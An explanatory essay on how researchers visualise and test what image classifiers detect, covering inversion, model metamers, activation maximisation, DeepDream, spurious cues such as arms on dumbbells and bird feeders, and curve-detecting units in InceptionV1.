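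Only the V's depend on the class. They are random, and the method has removed the negative ones, so over many filters they have the same effect as a single positive constant, whatever the class. That leaves the average of the filters that responded to the patch. If a patch had only two pixels, we could draw it as an arrow, say one pointing right. Random filters would point in every direction, but only those pointing at least partly to the right would respond to it. Averaging these cancels out their upward and downward parts, so the result points right, like the patch. Repeating this for every patch brings back the photograph, even though the network is untrained.

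The plain gradient keeps the negative V's, which cancel the positive ones and leave only noise. The DeconvNet also produces noise in this small network, because it sends the signal back through a filter whether or not the filter responded to the patch. When max-pooling is added, the switches send the signal back to the position with the largest activation, where the filter almost always did respond. The photograph then reappears in the DeconvNet's pictures too, though with some texture-like artefacts.

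The recovery works because convolutional filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand random 3 × 3-pixel filters are enough to recover the patches with an error below 0.1. When they replaced the convolutional layer with a fully connected one and shrank the image to 64 × 64 pixels, 70,000 hidden units still gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters did.

The argument needs adjusting for real networks, because trained filters do not point in every direction. Many first-layer filters detect edges, so a patch without edges activates few of them and is missing from the recovered picture. The recovery is therefore partial, but it still hardly depends on the class, because the weights leading into different neurons of the first fully connected layer have very similar distributions, at least in VGG-16, the 16-layer convolutional network that Nie and colleagues studied.

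Their experiments agree with the theory. In the small random network, only guided backpropagation recovered a recognisable photograph of a tabby cat. When they added max-pooling, the DeconvNet recovered it too. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both methods reproduced the cat in fine detail. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they then used each method to make pictures for two randomly chosen classes and measured how much the two pictures differed. The gradient's pictures differed far more than those from the other two methods, in both the trained and the random network.

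They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the trained network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient picture changed a great deal, but the other two stayed almost the same, which is strong evidence against using either method to explain the network's answer.

A large difference between classes does not show that a method marks the pixels that matter, so the results favour the gradient less than they seem to. The gradient's pictures also varied a lot between classes in the random network, where they were noise, and two pictures of noise differ greatly.

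It is unclear how far the critique applies to the AlexNet repair. Nie and colleagues' argument about the fully connected layer does not apply to Zeiler and Fergus's pictures, which started from single activations in the convolutional layers rather than from class scores. Copying also does not easily explain why one channel's projections showed the grass but not the objects in front of it. But the switches could still have carried over much of the fine detail in those projections from the photograph.

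Another experiment suggests why the repair could succeed anyway. Nie and colleagues took a trained VGG-16, randomised the weights of one layer at a time, and made new pictures with guided backpropagation. The pictures became blurry when the first convolutional layer was randomised but stayed clean when a late one was. If the DeconvNet behaves similarly, its pictures are informative about the early filters, which Zeiler and Fergus wanted to fix, but are much weaker evidence about why the network chose "Pomeranian".

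### Rebuilding an image from one layer

The switches also get in the way of anyone who wants to know what information a layer holds, because they bring in information from other layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, avoided them. Their method, inversion, starts with the activations that a photograph caused in one layer and searches for an image that causes the same ones. In slightly simplified form, it looks for the image *x* that minimises

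‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ·R(x)

Φ₀ is the layer's activations for the original photograph, and Φ(x) is its activations for the new image. The first term is small when the two sets of activations are close. R(x) penalizes unnatural images, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels along the gradient, without using the photograph itself.

The penalty has two parts. One discourages extreme pixel values. The other, called total variation, discourages large differences between neighbouring pixels:

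Σ [(xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)²]^(β/2)

With β = 1, the reconstructions contained small spikes. Setting β to 2 removed them but also washed out the edges. How a reconstruction looks therefore depends partly on choices unrelated to the network.

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each layer of a close copy of AlexNet for 100 photographs. They measured how far the reconstruction's activations were from the original's, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two different photographs. They tried three weights for the penalty and chose one for each layer, partly by eye, because they wanted images meaningful to a viewer.

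| Layer inverted | Error, weakest penalty | Error, chosen penalty | What the chosen reconstruction keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0% | 10.0% | Nearly everything in the photograph |
| Third convolution | 14.5% | 14.4% | A faithful but fuzzier photograph |
| Fifth convolution | 12.6% | 25.7% | A still fuzzier photograph |
| First fully connected layer | 12.4% | 18.6% | Parts similar to the original's, but not identical |
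| Class scores | 5.3% | 8.5% | Some of those parts |

The error is lowest for the class scores, even though their pictures are among the worst, because it compares activations rather than pixels. There are only 1,000 class scores to match, and a great many images match them well. When Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search several times on a photograph of a flamingo, the last layers gave images with several copies of the bird or its parts, in different places and sizes. These images produced nearly the same activations in those layers as the original photograph.

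The results suggest that AlexNet discards detail gradually, and that its convolutional layers keep much more of a photograph than labelling it requires. AlexNet's channels form two groups, one on each graphics card, which work independently in the early layers. Although nobody designed the groups to differ in this way, reconstructions from one contained mostly broad areas of colour, while those from the other contained mostly fine differences in brightness.

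The table also shows that a more natural-looking picture can match the activations less closely. At the fifth convolution, the chosen penalty doubled the error. With a much weaker penalty, the deepest layers gave images that matched the activations very accurately but barely resembled anything natural.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do the inversion. It recovered an image's colours and rough contours from the higher layers of the first network, and even from its class probabilities. A trained inverter learns what photographs usually look like, which helps it fill in missing detail. But that alone could not tell it the colours of a particular photograph, so some information about them must survive to the end of the first network.

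It is harder to tell whether the network uses this information. A layer can retain the colour of a wall even if nothing later in the network depends on it. Inversion shows what a suitable method can recover from a layer, which may be much more than the next layer uses.

In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added random noise to the activations of a layer and then searched for the image that best fitted the damaged activations. They used 64 ImageNet photographs and several networks, including VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, and the vision transformers DINOv2, trained on images without labels, and CLIP, trained on images with text.

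Reconstructions from the lower layers of VGG19 had a pixel correlation of at least 0.9 with the photograph, even when the damaged activations had a correlation of only 0.3 with the originals. The lower to middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP tolerated similar damage. Higher layers generally tolerated less.

Onoo and colleagues explain this by redundancy. These layers have many more activations than they need to identify a photograph, so a search can find the right image even if most of them are badly wrong. Their search also favoured smooth images, but the main result held without that preference. A good reconstruction is weak evidence about the exact activity in a layer, since very different patterns of activity would have given the same picture, and it can't show what a particular unit was doing.

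### Images that only the network recognises

Mahendran and Vedaldi noticed that unnatural images could match a layer's activations, but did not test how people see such images. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this systematically in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In vision research, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to a person, such as two mixtures of light that appear as the same yellow. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but causes almost the same activations in some layer of a network.

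If two images match at one layer, they also match at every later layer, since each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* likewise notes that metamers (different images that match at a given stage) of an early visual stage are also metamers of later stages, but not necessarily the reverse. The set of metamers for a photograph can therefore grow from layer to layer but never shrink. Some growth is desirable, because a network should give the same label to a leopard seen from the left and from the right. Feather and colleagues wanted to know whether the images a network treats as equivalent are also equivalent to people.

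They made metamers much as Mahendran and Vedaldi made reconstructions, but without penalizing unnatural images. The search started from noise and took 24,000 steps. An image counted as a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's more closely than the two images in any of a million random pairs of training images matched each other. These conditions make it unlikely that failed searches explain the results.

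Feather and colleagues made metamers from 400 photographs, 25 for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle and keyboard. The first experiment used five standard networks, including AlexNet and the deeper, widely used ResNet-50. Online, 22 participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by 0.3 seconds of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory test, people identified about 89% of unaltered photographs, and the online participants did at least as well.

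For most networks, people easily recognised metamers from the early layers, which look much like the original photographs. Their accuracy fell from layer to layer, and by the last layers they were nearly guessing. Many of these images looked like noise. The participants' mistakes did not follow a consistent pattern, so the images do not seem to have suggested any particular wrong answer. The networks recognised the metamers as well as they recognised the photographs.

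Five more networks trained on larger collections of images gave similar results, as did networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture and more on shape. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes designed to fool it, made the metamers significantly easier for people to recognise in every case. Metamers from the late layers of these networks were still harder to recognise than photographs.

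Feather and colleagues also tested the effect of penalising unnatural images, by adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties to the search for AlexNet's metamers and showing the results to 20 people. The penalties made the images easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than those from adversarially trained networks, and much harder than photographs. The images also tended to match the activations less well. At one early layer, only 2 of 400 met the conditions for a metamer when the penalty was at its strongest. Feather and colleagues wrote that such additions can "mask" how far a visualisation would otherwise diverge from anything meaningful to people.

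Suppose that inverting AlexNet's last layer gives a blurred flamingo. The flamingo depends on the activations, since most images would have produced quite different ones. But an image that looks like noise would fit them at least as well, and the flamingo was chosen over it because of the penalty, which isn't part of AlexNet. So the picture shows that a person with some knowledge of natural images could work out from the layer that the photograph contained a flamingo, but not that the layer represents the flamingo in a form like human perception.

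A penalty on unnatural images is a reasonable way to restrict the search if the aim is to learn which ordinary photographs a layer can tell apart. Faithfulness in the stronger sense concerns only those photographs, and a network in ordinary use is almost never given the noise-like images that an optimiser finds. Feather and colleagues themselves point out that networks often judge natural images much as people do and behave strangely on images far from their training data. Metamers matter more to anyone who expects a network to be given images made to exploit it, or who takes a natural-looking reconstruction as evidence that the network sees as people do.

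Nobody can compute metamers for a person's brain, so the experiment can't rule out that each person also treats some images as equivalent in ways that would baffle others. Feather and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, since changes to a network's training or design reduced the problem considerably. The search may also not give a typical sample of all the images that match a layer's activations. The unrecognisable images exist either way, but this possibility makes comparisons between networks less certain.

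### Matching several networks at once

Showing one network's metamers to other networks gave the most informative clue to the cause. Metamers from late layers of the standard ResNet-50 were generally unrecognisable to the other networks too. In an earlier version of the research, *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019), recognition by other networks fell off at about the same depth as recognition by people. Feather and colleagues concluded that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network rather than required by the task.

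If so, an image that matches the activations of several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025). They adjusted each image for one network for ten steps, then for the next network, and so on for 40,000 steps. They used layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

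Late-layer metamers of a single network were again unrecognisable. Those made with four convolutional networks together, including AlexNet, were recognisable even at the late layer, although the method didn't penalise unnatural images. Late-layer metamers made with four standard vision transformers together looked unnatural and were unrecognisable. Adversarially trained transformers gave natural-looking images, but other networks often mislabelled them.

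Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with about 25 other networks instead of people. This is a sensible substitute because Feather and colleagues had found that recognition by other networks correlates closely with recognition by people, but nobody has confirmed that the correlation holds for images made from several networks. With transformers, the natural-looking images were not the ones that other networks recognised, which is a reason for caution.

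*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the test to networks that take graphs (sets of linked items) as input instead of images.

Matching the activations of several networks serves the same purpose as a natural-image prior, without anyone having to specify what natural images look like. It has a similar drawback for understanding AlexNet in particular, because requiring a match with the other three networks excludes images that match only AlexNet. Those images show what is peculiar to AlexNet, and someone looking for a fault in one network would want to see them.

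## Google's dumbbells: drawing what a network looks for

Inversion and the DeconvNet both start from a photograph, whereas activation maximisation starts from a unit or a class and searches for the image that activates it most. In June 2015 Mordvintsev and colleagues ran such a search for the class "dumbbell" on a network they had designed at Google. The four images they published contain dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached.

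The engineers concluded that the network had "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell". They suggested that the cause might be that none of the training photographs had shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

### What the arms could establish

The conclusion about the network is reasonable. The only natural-image prior the post describes is the simple rule about image statistics, which cannot produce an arm. So the arms must have come mainly from the network, which means adding them raised the dumbbell score.

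The suggestion about the training photographs doesn't follow from the picture. Suppose a network's dumbbell score rises by 3 when an image contains a dumbbell and by 1 when it contains an arm. A search for the highest-scoring image then produces both, because each raises the score. A photograph of a dumbbell on a shelf still scores 3, and the network labels it correctly if no other class scores higher. Training could produce such a network even if most of the dumbbells in the photographs were lying on the floor, as long as arms appeared more often with dumbbells than elsewhere.

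In one real case, a minority of photographs had this effect. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for things that often appear alongside an object and are enough by themselves to make a classifier name that object. One was the bird feeder, which is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds and partly visible in another 15%. Even so, an image synthesised for one component of the hummingbird score shows a feeder and no bird, and four classifiers labelled photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird".

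Anyone with the training photographs could have tested the engineers' guess about dumbbells by counting how many of the dumbbell pictures include an arm. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) reports a similar count for faces. Software marked possible faces in all 1,431,093 images of the collection's competition set, and workers corrected the marks. Faces appear in 97.5% of the photographs of bridegrooms but only 0.1% of those of the rock beauty, a tropical fish. In 106 of the 1,000 categories, more than half of the images contain a face.

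The picture also doesn't show how often the network fails on dumbbells that nobody is holding, which would have to be measured with photographs of such dumbbells. *SpurLens* (2025) reports a related measurement for newer models that take in both images and text. The language model GPT-4 proposed 32 possible cues for each object, and the researchers measured how much the recognition rate depended on each cue. For dumbbells, the strongest cue in each of five models made a difference of between 6 and 12.7 percentage points. These strongest cues were a kettlebell, a yoga block, a fitness tracker and floor tiles. An arm was never the strongest cue, although photographs of a fitness tracker usually include one. Each difference is the largest of 32, so chance may account for part of the smaller ones.

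More direct evidence exists for the opposite mistake, labelling a photo "dumbbell" when it shows a person but no dumbbell. The supplement to the conference version, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), lists "athlete" as the false cue for dumbbells. Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs of athletes without dumbbells, each of which at least two of four classifiers labelled "dumbbell". They chose the photographs partly because classifiers got them wrong, so the collection shows that the mistake happens but not how often. None of the four classifiers was Google's network from 2015, but the finding makes the engineers' diagnosis more plausible.

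### Climbing the gradient

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximisation to see what units beyond the first layer respond to. They could have collected the training images that excited each unit most, but then they would have had to decide how many to keep and work out what the images had in common. So they searched among all possible images:

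x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation for the image *x*, with the network's weights held fixed, and ‖x‖ is the overall size of the pixel values (the square root of the sum of their squares). Without the limit ρ, the search could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give every pixel a random value between 0 and 1.
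2. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel a small step along the gradient.
4. Rescale the image so that its size is again ρ, the average for the images in the dataset.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the activation hardly rises any more.

A unit that takes in only four pixels in a row makes the search easy to follow. Say its activation is

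1.5a − 0.5b + 1.5c − 0.5d

where each pixel lies between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and keeping the pixels within that range replaces the rescaling. The gradient is (1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5) for every image. Starting from the random image (0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.7), the activation is 0.8. Adding 0.2 times the gradient gives (0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6), with an activation of 1.8. After seven steps the image is (1, 0, 1, 0), a stripe pattern with an activation of 3, and no other image does better.

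In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the software has to compute it again at every step. Different random starts can also lead to different images. Erhan and colleagues tried nine starts for each unit, using small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them, because nothing about such a network guarantees it. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units in the layer, and the responses suggested that most patterns were specific to their own unit.

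Simonyan and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to apply the search to the classes of an ImageNet network. In place of a fixed size they subtracted a penalty for large pixel values, and maximised

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the class score of the image *I* and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They used the score and not the probability that the softmax computes from it, because an image can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the others. An image could then earn a high probability for "dumbbell" mainly by containing very little evidence of anything else. When they tried maximising the probability anyway, the pictures were less clear. *Feature Visualization* reports the same experience, but adds that the softmax may simply make the search harder.

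### DeepDream

Google's engineers presented DeepDream in the same post as the dumbbells. The user picks a photograph and a whole layer rather than a single unit, and the software changes the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer already detects in it. It does this by maximising the sum of the squares of all the layer's activations.

The method amplifies because the activations are squared. The gradient of A² is 2A·∂A/∂x, so a unit's effect on the pixels is proportional to its current activation. If two units are equally sensitive to the pixels, one with an activation of 4 has four times the effect of one with an activation of 1. Suppose part of a cloud weakly excites a unit that responds to birds. The first step makes the cloud slightly more like a bird, which raises the activation and makes the next step larger. Repeated steps eventually produce a detailed bird in the sky.

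The result depends on the layer, the training photographs and the starting image. Early layers add strokes and simple ornamental patterns, while later ones tend to add whole objects. Mordvintsev and colleagues used a network trained mostly on images of animals to fill a cloudy sky with creatures, including mixtures they named "Pig-Snail" and "Dog-Fish". In other photographs, towers and pagodas appeared along the horizon, and birds and insects among leaves. The engineers also fed the output back into the network repeatedly, zooming in slightly each time, which produced an endless series of new scenes even from noise.

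They thought the technique gave a "qualitative sense" of how abstract a layer's features are. It is much less useful for finding out what any one unit responds to, because hundreds of units and the photograph all contribute to each picture.

### Why the unaided search returns noise

The noise from a search without a natural-image prior consists mainly of high-frequency patterns, in which brightness and colour change sharply from one pixel to the next. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit detects in photographs tends to appear as well, but the fine patterns obscure it, even when the step size is chosen carefully.

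*Feature Visualization* traces an important part of the problem to pooling and to filters that move more than one pixel at a time. A filter three pixels wide that moves along a row two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It covers pixels 3 and 5 twice but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. If all the weights are equal and every position sends back the same signal, pixels 3 and 5 receive twice as much gradient as their neighbours. Each step of the search therefore adds an alternating pattern to the image, whatever the unit responds to. Max-pooling also makes the gradient uneven, because it returns the signal to only one position in each neighbourhood. A deep network usually has several such layers.

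Erhan and colleagues obtained legible patterns with almost no prior. This may be partly because their images were small and their networks had fully connected layers, without pooling or moving filters.

Uneven gradients cannot fully explain the fine patterns, because the patterns do excite the units. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, slightly altered images like the panda that a network mistook for a busby. Training uses photographs, so it does little to stop a network from responding to patterns that photographs rarely contain. Olah and his co-authors say they do not fully understand why the patterns form.

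### Making the image more natural

*Feature Visualization* arranges the remedies along a spectrum, from a search with no constraints to a search through real photographs. Stronger constraints make the picture more realistic and more connected to how people use the network, but it may then include things that merely tend to appear together in photographs.

Frequency penalties suppress the fine patterns directly. One example is the total variation penalty that Mahendran and Vedaldi used for inversion. Blurring the image slightly after every step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges, but using a bilateral filter, which blurs the image while preserving strong edges, reduces this loss a little.

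With random shifts, the software moves, turns or resizes the image by a small random amount before each step, so only patterns that activate the unit in many slightly different positions survive. In the four-pixel example, moving the stripe by one pixel turns (1, 0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 0, 1), which has an activation of −1. The stripe's activation averages 1 over the two positions, while a white image's is 2 in both, so the search would drop the stripe. For most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, each of 2,560 steps included a shift of up to 16 pixels, a change of scale of up to 5%, a rotation of up to 5 degrees and a second shift of up to 8 pixels.

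The same images also relied on a technique that changes the direction of each step. The software adjusts the strengths of coarse and fine patterns rather than individual pixels, and scales them so that fine patterns no longer dominate. In principle this does not change which image is best, but it may change which of the many locally best images the search settles on. Olah and his co-authors were not sure whether the technique only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior.

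A learned model of images is a much stronger constraint. One common kind is a generator, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic image. The search adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels, so it can only return images the generator can make. More recent work uses diffusion models in a similar role. Learned models give the most photorealistic pictures, but it can be unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study. If Google's engineers had used a generator trained on photographs of gyms, the arms could have come from the generator, and the picture would have been much weaker evidence about the classifier.

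Diversity terms, which brought out the cats, foxes and cars of unit 55, reward images synthesised together for differing from one another. In *Feature Visualization* the measure of difference comes from work on artistic style. For each image, the software computes a table *G* that records which channels of a layer are active in the same places:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ (activation of channel i) × (activation of channel j), summed over all positions

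The diversity term then lowers the total whenever two images have similar tables. For one unit, the ordinary search gave a picture with eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Real photographs were broadly consistent with this, and included one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

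The diversity term can also add things unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways. One unit responds to many kinds of ball, but the diversity term did not clearly separate footballs, golf balls and tennis balls. *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) used a similar search to study which changes to an image leave a unit's response strong.

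### Two pictures of one unit

A frequency penalty can change a picture completely. Subtract from the four-pixel unit's activation the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

1.5a − 0.5b + 1.5c − 0.5d − (a − b)² − (b − c)² − (c − d)²

Pixels *a* and *c* stay at 1, because brightening them still helps. Darkening *b* raises the activation but makes *b* differ from both its neighbours. The two effects balance when 4(1 − b) = 0.5, which gives b = 0.875. Pixel *d* has only one neighbour, so the effects balance when 2(1 − d) = 0.5, which gives d = 0.75. The best image is now (1, 0.875, 1, 0.75), almost uniformly white.

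| Image | Activation | Penalty | Activation minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe (1, 0, 1, 0) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Nearly uniform (1, 0.875, 1, 0.75) | 2.19 | 0.09 | 2.09 |
| White (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

To judge which image shows what the unit detects, it helps to rewrite the activation as

0.5(a + b + c + d) + (a − b + c − d)

The first part measures brightness and the second measures how much the pixels alternate. In most photographs neighbouring pixels are similar, so the second part stays near zero and the activation mostly follows the brightness. For such photographs, the nearly uniform image shows more faithfully what the unit responds to, even though it activates the unit less.

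But the unit does respond to stripes, which the nearly uniform image doesn't show. Someone who had seen only that image would expect white to activate the unit most, but the stripe activates it more with half as much light. The difference would matter for photographs of finely striped cloth, and for anyone worried about images made to exploit the network.

The researcher also chooses the weight of the penalty. With an eighth of the penalty, the best image is still the full stripe, and with a quarter it is (1, 0.5, 1, 0). A researcher can therefore get several quite different pictures of this unit without changing the unit.

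### Tuning until the pictures make sense

Researchers have made such choices largely by looking at the results. In *Iterative Tweaking and the Interpretation of Feature Visualization*, an essay for the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems, Crook (2021) describes how the software adjusts the pixels to raise a unit's activation, while the researchers adjust the software until they can make sense of the pictures.

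Published work supports this description. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new priors because earlier ones had "produced less recognizable images". *Feature Visualization* favours changing the step direction partly because the results "seem a lot better".

Crook compares this to a psychologist who tries many statistical analyses and reports the one with a significant result, without really having tested a hypothesis. The network is the data, the search procedure is the analysis, and the researcher's sense that a picture is intelligible is the threshold for significance. Tuned pictures therefore can't confirm that units respond to things people recognise, because the researchers would have changed any method that failed to show it. Crook adds that nobody has conclusively proved that the fine patterns are absent from natural photographs. If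 they are present, removing them from the picture may remove something the classifier uses.

The criticism is convincing for general claims, such as that the hidden layers of networks are interpretable, but it applies less to the arms on the dumbbells. Researchers tuned the search to give recognisable images, but there is no sign that anyone tuned it to add arms. One could check how much the tuning contributes by running the same search on a network with random weights, since any recognisable objects in those pictures would have to come from the method.

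Selective publication is a bigger problem for the dumbbell example. Mordvintsev and colleagues published pictures of only a few classes, and probably included dumbbells because the result was striking. The example shows that a picture can expose a false cue, but not how often this happens. Crook doesn't want researchers to give up the method either, and considers exploration a necessary first step when they can't yet form a clear hypothesis.

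### Pastoral scenery from Yahoo's filter

In 2016, Yahoo published a filter for pornographic images that scores how likely an image is to be unsuitable for work. For the post *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*, Gabriel Goh used a generator trained on an unrelated collection of natural images to search for the images with the highest and lowest scores. The highest-scoring images were clearly pornographic. The lowest-scoring ones all had what Goh called a "distinct pastoral quality", with hills and streams, though they could have shown almost anything that wasn't pornographic. Goh thought this was probably due to the photographs used as examples of safe images when training the filter.

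For Offert, the result concerns a category that people define only by what it excludes. "Not pornography" covers spreadsheets, kittens and car parks and has no typical appearance, yet the filter seems to associate it with particular visual features. Offert argues that Yahoo had built a very specific idea of what is safe into the filter, and that this is especially troubling when outsiders cannot see the training photographs.

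Goh found a more mechanical reason why a negative category could have a picture at all. The last layer has two neurons, one for unsafe images and one for safe ones. If their outputs are *u* and *s*, the softmax gives the score

eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ)

An image can lower this score by reducing *u* or by raising *s*. A very low score requires something that excites the safe neuron more than the other, because equal outputs from the two neurons give a score of 0.5. The absence of pornography is therefore not enough, and here the search found scenery. Goh considered scenery a fair rule of thumb for recognizing safe images in the real world, since pornography rarely has a pastoral painting in the background.

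The landscapes probably do reflect the filter, because random images from the same generator looked more like abstract art. But the generator limits what the search can find. If it could not draw text, no page of text would appear, even if one excited the safe neuron more than the landscapes did. The pictures also show only the extreme end of the scale. They are no evidence that the filter treats an office or a kitten as unsafe, so they only partly support Offert's claim about a specific idea of safety. Since Yahoo published the weights, outsiders can test the filter on photographs of offices, or put a landscape behind an unsafe image and see how far the score falls. To find out why the filter favours landscapes, they would need the training photographs.

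### Pictures as hypotheses

Many of these objections matter less if a synthesised image only has to suggest what to test. It doesn't matter that researchers tuned the method, or that the prior contributed some of the detail, as long as someone then tests the suggestion on photographs. *Towards Open Computer Vision Methods* (2020) makes a related case from the digital humanities. It applies feature visualisation to networks trained on ImageNet and on a small art-historical collection, and reports that the method can reveal unexpected features that heat maps cannot detect. Olah and his co-authors make the stronger claim that synthesised images separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. Later experiments on people tested this claim.

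Neuhaus and colleagues built the step from picture to test into their method. They split each class score into components that together account for how the training photographs of that class differ:

class score = α₁ + α₂ + … + a constant

For hummingbirds, one component corresponds to the feeder. They then generated an image for each of the 128 components that varied most in a class, starting from plain grey and limiting the total change. They kept the ten images that the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. A researcher looked at each image beside five training photographs and their heat maps, which took about 45 seconds per class. After a second person checked the results, 322 false cues remained, in 233 of the 1,000 classes.

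In principle, researchers could have found the cues from the training photographs alone. The synthesised images were most useful for judging how much harm a cue could do. If the network confidently labels an image of a feeder without a bird "hummingbird", it can produce that label from the feeder alone. The 2015 pictures could not show that arms alone would produce the label "dumbbell", because they contained dumbbells as well.

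Neuhaus and colleagues then searched for real photographs. They ranked the 9 million images in OpenImages, a public collection, by how strongly each one excited a component, and picked out those that showed the cue without the object. They had synthesised their earlier pictures with an adversarially trained network, because an ordinary one would have produced meaningless noise. Three ordinarily trained classifiers often made the same mistakes on the photographs, so what the pictures suggested was also true of other networks. Neuhaus and colleagues take this as evidence that the fault lies mainly in the training photographs.

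They also used the components to repair the network without retraining it. When a component with a false cue would raise a class score, the repaired network leaves out that contribution. To test this, they collected ten photographs each of bird feeders without hummingbirds, buildings and canals without gondolas, and American flags without flagpoles. They didn't use the network to choose the photographs. The original network gave the wrong label suggested by the cue to six of the feeder photographs, eight of the canal scenes and seven of the flags. The repaired network did so for three, four and none. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 57.4% to 56.8%, partly because the original network had labeled some of them correctly from the false cue alone.

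## Curve detectors and CLIP: testing what a picture suggests

Neuhaus and colleagues could test what a picture suggested by checking the labels a network gave to photographs. A guess about a unit in the middle of a network is harder to test, because the unit doesn't produce a label that can be checked. For *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to spend a week on such a guess about ten units of InceptionV1, but they spent months.

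The ten units belong to a layer named mixed3b, a few layers from the pixels. Images synthesised for them show curves, at a different angle for each unit. Cammarata and colleagues chose these units partly because they are convenient to test. Curves are only slightly more complex than the edges that first-layer filters detect, software can draw any number of them, and people can trace the units' connections back to the input. The researchers hoped to persuade sceptics who doubted that units respond to describable properties of images.

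"This unit detects curves" can mean that curves themselves cause the response, rather than something that tends to accompany them. It can also mean that the unit responds to curves of many sizes and colours, or that it responds to nothing else that matters. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Ten units that respond to curves

The synthesised images always contained curves, even when the search included a term that rewarded variety. The units are therefore unlikely to resemble unit 55, which responds to cats, foxes and cars. But a search for the strongest response can miss a weaker response to something else.

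To look for one, Cammarata and colleagues sampled photographs from across the full range of activations of one unit, number 379. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the synthesised image, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. Straight lines tended to produce activations near zero. Curves turned more than 45 degrees from the unit's preferred angle produced the most negative values, measured before ReLU set them to zero.

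Many of the photographs that activated the unit most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied each of the previous layer's activations by its weight to get its contribution to the unit's activation. The images they synthesised from these contributions showed curves.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing angle and images with no curve. The groups matched different levels of activation well, but many images that activated the unit had no curve that Cammarata had noticed. The images synthesised from the contributions seemed to show subtle curves in many of them, and the researchers concluded that in these cases the unit was better at finding curves than a person. This step in the argument is weak because it uses the synthesised images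 to overrule human labels that were meant to be an independent check. Many units in the previous layer respond to lines and curves, so a picture built from them may look curved whatever was in the photograph.

The unit is active in only 11% of cases, and usually only weakly. To judge which activations matter, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs, so an activation of 500 in one image out of 1,000 counts as much as an activation of 5 in one image out of ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. That may be right, but the claim that the unit responds only to curves is much less secure than the claim that it responds to them at all.

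Researchers tested the ten units as a family by rotating photographs. As a curve turned away from one unit's preferred angle, that unit's activation fell and another's rose. Together, the ten units cover the full circle, apart from some gaps that other units help to fill. Those other units respond to curves at two different angles, like the unit that Gorton's sparse autoencoder later split.

Drawn curves gave the clearest evidence. The researchers varied the angle and radius of simple computer drawings, and some raised a unit's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The drawings that activated the unit most had much the same angle and curvature as its synthesised image. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Since the drawings contain no clocks, they also show that a curve is enough to cause the response, without any projection.

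The researchers then drew angles to check whether the units respond to any shape with the right slant. An angle excited a unit somewhat when one side lined up with part of the unit's preferred curve, and more when both sides did. Rounding off the corner raised the activation further.

The same drawings exposed a fault that the synthesised images had not suggested. The units respond to curves in general, but a barely visible change in a curve's angle or radius can shift their activation by several standard deviations.

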